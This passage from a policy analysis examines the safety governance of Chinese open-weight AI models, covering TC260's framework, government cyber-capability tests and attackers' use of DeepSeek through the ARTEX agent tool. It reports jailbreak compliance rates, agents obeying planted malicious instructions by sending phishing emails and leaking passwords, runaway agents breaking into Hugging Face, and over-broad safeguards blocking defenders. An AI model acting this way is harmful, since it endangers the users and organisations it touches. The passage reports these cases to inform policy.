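Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. The tests would change as the technology changes. This would answer part of Carnegie's criticism because it identifies who should do the assessing. For open-weight models, the third party would have to do its work before the weights are published, and it would need permission and time to modify the model. CNR does not report that Li or Wang discussed tests of modified models.

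Under version 3.0, according to CNR, companies are expected to build safety requirements into the design, development, launch, operation and retirement of their products. Developers of open-weight models need to run their most important tests before the model is in operation, because launch is their last chance to apply a safety requirement to every copy.

More specific proposals were already circulating in China. In July 2026, a CCTV new-media account called for tests of dangerous capabilities before release and rules on derivative versions afterwards. HK01 republished the article in *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*. The proposal came from people in the AI industry and has no legal force, but it addresses the gang's model more directly than TC260's 2025 call for better assessment of flaws.

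### Marginal risk and recall

TC260 did not use the idea of marginal risk in version 1.0. The closest wording in SESEC's English text is a warning that AI could be "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who want to make or use weapons of mass destruction. This compares people who have AI with people who don't, rather than comparing a new model with those people can already download.

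TC260 made similar comparisons in the later editions. In 2025 it wrote that open-source models make it easier to train malicious models, and in 2026 that AI greatly lowers the technical barrier to cyberattacks. These statements may well be true, but they don't help a regulator judge how much risk a new release adds when earlier releases can already teach novices to break into servers. The version 3.0 entry on safety mechanisms doesn't measure this marginal risk either, because it compares open-source models with closed ones.

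These warnings alone give a regulator no reason to treat a later model that adds no harm more leniently than the first model to make a skill downloadable. However, they do not measure each release against the one before it, so they avoid the problem of many small increases in risk that Bengio and colleagues describe.

The wording in version 1.0 that comes closest to addressing recall is an instruction to developers: "Commercial versions should be capable of reverting to previous versions if necessary." Reverting works for a hosted model, but people who have downloaded the new version of an open-weight model can keep it. According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 also includes the ability to return to earlier versions among its research and development measures.

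In 2026, TC260 came closer to the International AI Safety Report's emphasis on the fact that nobody can recall released weights. It used the phrase 无法实现全局更新修复, which means that updating and repairing all copies is impossible. This describes the accounting company's problem, but repair and recall are different. Repairing every copy would fix the company's invoice model and restore the refusals in the gang's copy. Recalling every copy would take the model away from the gang, but the accounting company would also lose its product.

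In practice, repair and recall are both problems because the developer doesn't control the copies. TC260's point about repair makes it hard to deny that recall is impossible too, but TC260 did not say so in that passage. Nor did it argue there that developers should need stronger evidence of safety before they publish.

### Which standards bind, and whom?

All three editions of the framework are guidance, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal. But Wen called version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can use to supervise companies, so a company that depends on the goodwill of the Cyberspace Administration has a reason to follow it. Version 3.0 has less effect on foreign companies that download Chinese models, and none on gangs that hide their identity.

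Guidance from TC260 can also become binding. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, describes how the framework feeds into national standards, then into industry-specific rules, and finally into how companies grade their own risks. The process can be quick. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards it would need. Sheehan and Singer report that some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

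The most important new standard is a mandatory national one for the safety of AI agents. China has begun drafting it, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry had already issued a policy in May 2026 requiring developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents.

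| Document | Status | Effect on released weights |
|---|---|---|
| TC260's framework, all editions | Guidance | Regulators can use it to judge companies |
| Standards on labelling AI-generated content | In effect by October 2025 | Someone who runs a private copy can leave the labels out, even where this is illegal |
| Standard for grading the risks of AI applications | Drafting began in September 2025 | Covers uses of a model more naturally than its publication |
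| Policy on AI agents | Issued in May 2026 | Developers can intervene in agents they control, but not in those others build from their weights |
| Safety standard for AI agents | Being drafted as a mandatory standard | Could cover an agent built on downloaded weights |

A standard for AI agents could apply indirectly to open-weight models. If the accounting company's invoice reader can make payments by itself, it is an agent, and a mandatory standard could require a person to approve each change of bank account. That would have stopped the fraud even if the base model still had its flaw. But such a rule works only if regulators can find and inspect the company, and the publisher of the base model might have no duties under it.

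China also has binding rules for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration introduced before the TC260 framework. How far rules on services apply to open releases depends partly on whether publishing weights counts as providing a service. TC260's framework is only guidance, so it can't settle that question.

In Version 1.0, TC260 gave separate guidelines to developers and service providers without defining either group. Developers should test their models, manage different versions and report security problems found in testing. Providers should monitor risks in real time, report incidents to the authorities and reserve the right to end a service when they detect misuse. A company that hosts a model can do all of this, but one that has only published the model file can do the developer's part and has no service to end when someone misuses a copy.

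Three organisations might use the same open-weight model in different ways. Its developer offers it through an app and also publishes the weights. A cloud company downloads the weights and sells access to the public. A hospital runs a copy on its own computers for its doctors. The app and the cloud product are both services in the ordinary sense of the word. Under version 1.0, the hospital would be a user in a key area, and should audit the system regularly and be able to switch quickly to human decisions if something goes wrong.

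It is hard to decide whether a developer's download page counts as a service. If it doesn't, a developer could avoid a provider's duties by closing its app and leaving only the download page, even though the model would then be harder to supervise. If it does, regulators would have to decide which duties a publisher can meet. A publisher can realistically test a model before release and warn users about newly found flaws, but it can't realistically monitor every copy, so requiring that would amount to a ban on open weights.

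## Do other tests of the same Chinese models agree?

British and American government tests support two conclusions of the Chinese assessments and the Report: the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and their refusals offer little protection. But Chinese and foreign testers have rarely run the same test on the same version of a model, so most differences between their numbers are not disagreements. Investigators have also found attackers using Chinese models against real targets, which is evidence about harm that test scores can't provide.

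Two institutes did most of the foreign testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has a more political task, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI announced its first DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary said that "American AI dominates", but CAISI's scores are more useful than such statements.

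### Four to seven months behind on cyberattacks

In July 2026, Britain's AISI estimated how far Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail closed models by finding earlier closed models with similar scores and counting the months between release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the capability lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

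The larger test set had 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight would usually need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

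A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best closed models for cyberattacks, so on this test V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

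AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence, because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. A few months earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory had found that other models consistently failed challenges that needed long planning.

During the lag, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar skills without the safeguards. But in April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that the institute had seen. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of February, so defenders can't infer from its four-month lag how long open-weight models will take to match those of April.

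The institute also cautions against extending its results to other capabilities, since it tested only cyber skills. A model could be four months behind in hacking and much further behind in biology, or the reverse. The results may slightly understate the open-weight models' abilities, because the institute did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them.

The Chinese models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, so a low success rate is less reassuring for a cheap model. If V4-Pro had a hypothetical 2% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 71 would be about 76%. This calculation fails if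 the model always stalls at the same step.

V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally led it to refuse a task, but they did not prevent AISI from completing its evaluation. AISI concludes that publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The Report takes a similar position. TC260 makes the narrower point that nobody can repair every copy.

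### Eight months behind, or two?

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

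To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from the design of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

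The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference between the two-month and eight-month figures. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included questions that developers could not have found online. V4 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on the mathematics benchmarks, but scored 44% on a private programming test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. When both DeepSeek and CAISI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score. DeepSeek's numbers can therefore be accurate and still make the model look better than it is.

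CAISI's figure of eight months doesn't conflict with the British institute's five months for short cyber tasks either, because CAISI's figure gives equal weight to five areas and cyber is only one of them. V4 Pro scored 32% on the cyber part and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, but this part is also less certain because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks.

| Model | Tester | Area | Lag |
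|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five areas combined | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its data | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |

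These figures fit the Report's estimate of less than a year, which came from a general index and from older models.

### Earlier DeepSeek and Kimi models

CAISI had also tested the Chinese models of 2025. CAISI published these cyber scores in December of that year, when it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking:

| Model | Access | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
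| Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Open weights | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open weights | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open weights | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open weights | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open weights | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The best comparison for judging Kimi K2 Thinking's marginal risk is gpt-oss, which people could already download, rather than GPT-5, which outperformed Kimi. Kimi scored eight points higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known vulnerabilities, and more than nine points lower on the capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench. Kimi's release therefore added some skill at attacking known vulnerabilities, but the scores don't show any added skill at capture-the-flag challenges.

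The same evaluation tested an Alibaba model, Qwen3-Next-80B, only for political censorship, so the results can't confirm or contradict Shanghai AI Laboratory's ratings of Alibaba's models.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched it and before its weights were public. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models.

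ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, and gets credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. K3 never achieved it, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

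On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

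Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's reliability precisely. It succeeded once, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in three of ten attempts when AISI tested it earlier, but with so few attempts, that difference alone doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 was more reliable. The average number of steps and the browser results are better evidence that K3 was behind the leaders.

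The single success still matters for marginal risk. In the institutes' earlier tests, only closed models completed this attack. K3's weights have since become public under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 was far from the most capable model, but it may have been the first with this skill that anyone could download.

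The institutes also switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full skill. Users of the public versions face those safeguards, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The skill gap between K3 and the American models is therefore wider than the gap in what an ordinary attacker could get from them. The institutes could not test how K3 would behave after fine-tuning because its weights had not yet been released.

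### Refusals

CAISI found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models about ten months before the K3 test. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek-R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested.

On average, agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions an attacker had planted in their work. In simulations, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. This is a measured example of the kind of flaw TC260 means when it warns about defect propagation.

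SaferAI, a non-profit, found even weaker refusals in GLM-5.2, which refused none of the cyberattack or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's report. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI also estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models in both areas. The cyber estimate must therefore rest on GPT-5.5 or on incomplete results for Opus 4.7.

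"Dual-use" tasks have both legitimate and harmful purposes, so refusing them is not always right. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use closed models to investigate. Their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. GLM-5.2's refusal rate of zero is still a bad sign, because it means the model did not distinguish between the requests it received.

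Given these results, the difference between as-released and modified-model tests is smaller for some Chinese models. If a model already refuses almost nothing, removing its refusals helps an attacker little, so an as-released test comes close to measuring the worst misuse possible without further training. The difference remains large for models with strong refusals and for attackers who can fine-tune a model to add new skills.

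Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they gave no test scores. An independent test of K3.1 Pro should check whether fine-tuning restores the missing skills, because a change that only made the model refuse more would be easy to reverse. People who prefer the original K3 can still use it.

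### The same models in Chinese and foreign tests

The closest comparisons between Chinese and foreign results are these:

| Subject | Chinese result | Foreign result | Is it the same test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, science questions | Shanghai AI Laboratory: 69.7 on GPQA Diamond | CAISI: 81.3 on GPQA | Same version and probably the same questions, but separate set-ups |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, cyberattacks | Shanghai AI Laboratory: below the yellow line | CAISI: 36.0 on CVE-Bench, 35.5 on Cybench | Same version, no common scale |
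| DeepSeek models, refusals | Concordia AI: only GPT and Claude models consistently above 80 on StrongReject | CAISI: R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak | Different questions, possibly different versions |
| Kimi K2, cyberattacks | Shanghai AI Laboratory: models solved easier challenges and failed those needing long plans | CAISI: K2 Thinking scored 40.0 on Cybench | Possibly different versions |
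| GLM, cyberattacks | Shanghai AI Laboratory: the same general finding, with GLM-4.7 among the models | AISI: GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind | Different versions and tasks |
| Best Cybench score of any model | Concordia AI: 40.0 | CAISI: 73.5, by GPT-5 | Same benchmark, separate set-ups |

No row is enough to show that the tests disagree. The closest is R1-0528 on science questions, where scores for the same version of the model differ by almost 12 points. But the number of attempts, the instructions and the length of answer a tester allows can all change a score. CAISI warns that its results on one programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers' for such reasons.

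Comparing scores from different testers can therefore produce a false ranking. On science questions, CAISI found that R1-0528 beat OpenAI's gpt-oss by ten points, but Shanghai AI Laboratory's score for R1-0528 (69.7) is slightly below CAISI's score for gpt-oss (71.2). On Cybench, CAISI found GPT-5 far ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking, but CAISI's score for Kimi is the same as Concordia AI's top score (40.0), so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that Kimi equalled the best model in the world.

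Comparing the order of the models within each assessment is safer. Shanghai AI Laboratory found that the best Chinese models of mid-2025 were close to the leaders in knowledge but mostly further behind on long tasks with tools. CAISI found a similar pattern. R1-0528 was less than one point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but 38 points behind on Cybench. Both Concordia AI and CAISI found that the leading American models were stronger than DeepSeek's on refusals.

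Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line reflects a judgement about danger, which none of these scores do. CAISI found that R1-0528 was worse than GPT-5 at cyber tasks. This is consistent with the laboratory's rating below the line, but it would also be consistent with a higher rating, because a model can be weaker than the leading model and still be dangerous.

There is too little evidence on hazardous biology to compare results. The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models it tested in 2025. The British study covered only cyber skills, and CAISI's science benchmarks measure ordinary scientific ability. SaferAI tested biology on GLM-5.2, a later model than any the laboratory rated, so its result can't show whether the earlier models were in the yellow zone.

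### DeepSeek in real attacks

On 17 October 2026, an espionage group with links to China began using an AI attack program called ARTEX. The security company CrowdStrike calls the group Vapor Panda. Within 11 days, the group had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

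ARTEX is scaffolding with no model of its own. It gives a language model access to hacking tools, divides an intrusion into tasks and keeps a shared record of what its agents have found. Vapor Panda ran it mainly on DeepSeek, and also on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person chose the targets and gave instructions at important points, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

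Figures for the damage differ because they are based on different criteria. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers did further work inside the networks of nine organisations. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives a figure of about 140, which combines confirmed intrusions with others in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

A CrowdStrike executive told Kapko that the attacks showed nothing new apart from their speed and scale. He said that human attackers typically type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. When the group attacked a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file containing keys that the victim had probably never replaced. Replacing the keys would have blocked that route whichever model the attackers used.

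Other investigators have also found attackers using DeepSeek. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said in August 2026 that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. Its chief analyst says in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that DeepSeek is popular because it is reasonably capable and has very weak safeguards. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run.

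The FBI described a similar pattern in an alert on 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models dominated. The two institutes tested V4 Pro, not Flash. Attackers seem to choose a cheap model that is good enough, so tests of the most capable open-weight model may not cover the one that causes the most harm.

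These attacks are evidence about DeepSeek models, but not necessarily about open weights. Neither Kapko nor Help Net Security says whether Vapor Panda ran a downloaded copy or paid for a hosted service. If the group used a service, the host could have closed its account, and a closed model with equally weak safeguards would have been just as useful. Publishing the weights removed a way to stop the attack only if the group ran its own copy.

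### What did DeepSeek add?

The attacks look most serious when compared with manual hacking. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's judgment that the agents probably let one operator use a wider range of techniques against more targets at once than manual work would allow. Much of that benefit may come from ARTEX, which would also have made other models more useful.

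Attackers did not need DeepSeek for AI-assisted hacking because they had alternatives. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Vapor Panda was already using a second model. Another group used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and a seller of hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, NDTV reports.

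It may still have made the work easier, since TeamT5 says attackers want Western models but find their safeguards harder to bypass. Closed services can also ban accounts, but attackers can steal access to other people's accounts. Amazon found an operation that used stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA.

Small criminal groups may benefit most from DeepSeek's lower price. ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) during one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, 14 times the token limit in the British institute's simulated network attack. If costs rose in proportion, the intrusion would have cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Opus. These figures are rough because Vapor Panda may have used a different DeepSeek model. A government-backed group can afford either, but the saving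 could matter to a small extortion gang that attacks hundreds of companies and expects most attempts to fail.

None of this shows how much risk DeepSeek's latest release adds, because attackers could already download earlier Chinese models and American ones such as gpt-oss. Tech Policy Press asks whether any group has the skill, computing power and motive to attack but is held back because existing open models are not good enough. It is unclear whether Vapor Panda was such a group. It relied on old stolen credentials and familiar techniques, so it may not have needed a better model. But iTnews reports that a Google researcher called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers. Such attackers might gain more from a better model. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with little technical expertise run complex attacks.

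To find out what a new release added, investigators would need to know which version the attackers ran and how often its predecessor failed at the same work. If the attackers used a hosted service, the host may have some of this information. If they ran the weights on their own servers, investigators would have to recover it from those servers.

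## How do Chinese experts weigh the benefits of open release against its risks?

Attackers chose DeepSeek partly because it rarely refuses, and in July the defenders at Hugging Face turned to open-weight models because the safeguards of closed models obstructed their work. On 30 September 2026, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI published *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?*, an essay on how China weighs such benefits and risks. A month later, he and Erik Lindblad wrote in the headline of an article that China's new AI export controls were "not the end of open weight". Tse and colleagues take a similar position in their framework, which sets conditions for publishing weights but does not oppose it.

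Concordia AI had also put open weights on the agenda of a forum it held in July during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The speakers included Bengio, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. At a flagship forum of the same conference, Bengio proposed mandatory safety verification, standardised risk management and a fair distribution of AI's gains, according to Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development*. His proposals were about AI in general, but for open weights, verification and fair distribution can conflict, because verification can delay a release that would have spread the gains.

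In August, a Tsinghua research centre devoted a podcast to Kimi K3, with the policy scholar Chen Tianhao and the entrepreneur Li Xiaojian as guests. According to the programme notes in Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), the speakers spent about seven and a half minutes on the reasons for openness, four on the governance problems of more powerful open models, and more than 20 on safety evaluation and AI agents. TC260 had similar priorities in version 3.0 of its framework.

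### The case for openness

One question in the Tsinghua discussion was whether open models can be global public goods. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can shut others out. Published weights meet both conditions, but the computers needed to run them meet neither. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than one graphics card can hold. A rural clinic won't run K3 itself, but a university or software company in the same country could run it on rented servers and build something for the clinic.

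In *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua mainly argues that open weights bring advanced and affordable AI to less developed countries. Moonshot's API price for K3 is a third of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5, and Xinhua describes the two models' coding performance as comparable. A model doesn't have to be the best to be useful in this way. Meinhardt and colleagues note that people took up DeepSeek's models in 2025 because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough. Open weights also help researchers, because a saved copy lets them repeat an experiment years later, while a company can change or retire a hosted model at any time.

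Xinhua also argues that if the leading developers keep their technology private, a few companies and countries will control both the benefits and the risks. Anthropic, for example, has made its Mythos Preview model available only to selected organisations. The selection may be sensible, but governments that are not on the list have no say in it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues treat this irreversibility as a reason for caution, but it is the main attraction for users who could be denied access to a closed model.

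This argument applies better to open weights in general than to the present market. According to Xinhua, Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. Meinhardt and colleagues put the share at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, though the two counts may use different methods. Users who build on these models can keep the versions they have, but they depend on a handful of Chinese companies for better ones.

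The Hugging Face attack gave supporters of openness their best example of defensive use. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that some Chinese commentators contrasted OpenAI's runaway agents with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used in its defence. Others were more worried about what such models could do and how Chinese organisations should prepare. Both reactions are reasonable, because GLM-5.2 was useful for working without any check on who was using it, and it would work the same way for an intruder. Closed developers could give some defenders similar help by approving trusted users in advance, but a company under attack may not have applied for approval.

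Chinese readers also hear the case for openness from Americans. In August, Sina News' *美国AI业界人士：中国开放模型更有利于维护AI安全* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that more people in the American AI industry consider China's open-weight models better for safety than closed ones. The article is evidence that this argument circulates in China, but it doesn't establish whether Chinese experts believe it.

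China has reasons to favor open release that have little to do with safety. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that openness helps make up for a shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for. Chinese companies might therefore publish their weights even if the safety arguments for openness were weak, though these motives don't make those arguments wrong.

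### The case for limits

Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, is the chief AI scientist at Tencent, which publishes the weights of some of its models. In November 2026 he told an audience in Hong Kong that the cyber abilities of models, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a threshold where they could do real harm (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). If Yao is right that the threshold is still ahead, earlier releases may have been acceptable, but their good record is weak evidence that later ones will be safe.

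Tse and colleagues make the most detailed Chinese case for limits on open release, setting a lower threshold for open weights and calling for worst-case testing. Concern was growing well before their framework appeared, and Sheehan and Singer saw it in Chinese standards work in 2025. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported that by July 2026 policy analysts were warning that regulation might be about to change.

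Chinese experts disagree about how close the danger is. According to Cheung and Wang, leading Chinese AI founders say a shortage of computing power leaves China roughly two years behind the United States. British and American testers estimate that the best Chinese models lag by four to eight months. If the founders are right, American companies would probably encounter the worst dangers long before Chinese models could pose them. Yao's warning fits the shorter estimates better. The founders have a motive to make the gap sound large, because it strengthens their case for more chips.

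They also disagree about the remedy. Tencent and Moonshot weakened the cyber capabilities of recent models before releasing them, whereas Tse and colleagues think a developer should keep the weights private if a modified version is too dangerous. Weakening a model makes it less useful to people who defend networks, while keeping the weights private rules it out for anyone who needs a local copy.

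People also disagree about who is causing the problem. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Chinese state media have accused Anthropic's chief executive of self-interest for proposing a slower pace. But *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, treated the Hugging Face attack as more than an American failure. ChinaTalk quotes the newspaper's conclusion that AI safety research can no longer avoid the question of how to detect and stop agents that act together in this way.

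Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's view of open weights. Based on China's response to COVID-19, she expects the government would then restrict open release and not share what had happened. This would give the cautious experts the limits they want, but foreign defenders might not learn what had gone wrong.

### Does the capability lag give defenders time?

The argument from the lag is that defenders can fix flaws before open-weight models are able to find them. For example, a closed model might find a flaw in hospital software in January that an open-weight model could not find until July. If the software company writes a fix and the hospitals install it before July, attackers get the open-weight model too late to use it on that flaw.

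The argument depends on how quickly people install repairs. Suppose that half of the hospitals still at risk install the repair every three months. After *t* months, the share still at risk is 0.5 raised to the power *t* ÷ 3. The figures are invented, but they show what happens when the lag gets shorter or the work starts late:

| Capability lag | Still at risk if work starts at once | Still at risk if work starts three months late |
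|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16% | 31% |
| 6 months | 25% | 50% |
| 4 months | 40% | 79% |
| 2 months | 63% | 100% |

A three-month delay in preparing defences does as much damage as open-weight models catching up with closed ones three months sooner. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Many defenders also can't use the strongest closed models, which their developers reserve for selected organisations. A hospital without access, either directly or through its suppliers, gains little from the months before an open-weight model catches up.

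Defenders with access to AI models have found many more software vulnerabilities. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Chinese and foreign scientists, puts the increase at more than 1,000% in some critical software. People still have to repair each flaw and persuade users to install the repair, so more discoveries could lengthen the backlog.

The lag may also be short in cyber capabilities, where it matters most. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, reports that a new Moonshot model scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. In June, American officials were debating how to release Mythos 5, and Colville was writing in November, so the interval was about five months. One benchmark can't establish that the models are equally good at real attacks. But Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber material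 from the training data, so the result also suggests that data filters can't be relied on to stop a coding model from learning to hack.

The best reply is that a developer can time the release to follow repairs instead of hoping that defenders will finish in time. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3. If a developer waits for the most important repairs, even a five-month lag can protect the systems that matter most. After release, defenders whom the closed developers had left out can use the model too.

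This reply is convincing for known flaws in well-run systems. It is less convincing for organisations that ignore warnings, or for flaws that only a later, fine-tuned version would find. It is weaker still in biology, because a software update cannot stop a pathogen. The nearest equivalents, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, require suppliers around the world to cooperate, and a few months is unlikely to be enough time.

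### Does outside scrutiny make open models safer?

Outsiders can run some tests only when they have a model's weights. The British and American institutes could not fine-tune Kimi K3 because they lacked its weights, while the researchers from Waterloo and FAR.AI could modify every model they studied.

Scrutiny works well when a model does something that both its developer and its users want to stop. Researchers investigated reports that Qwen models were contacting Alibaba's servers without permission, and Colville says the follow-up work pointed to an accident. Alibaba wants to protect its reputation and its customers want to protect their data, so both have a reason to correct the fault once someone has described it.

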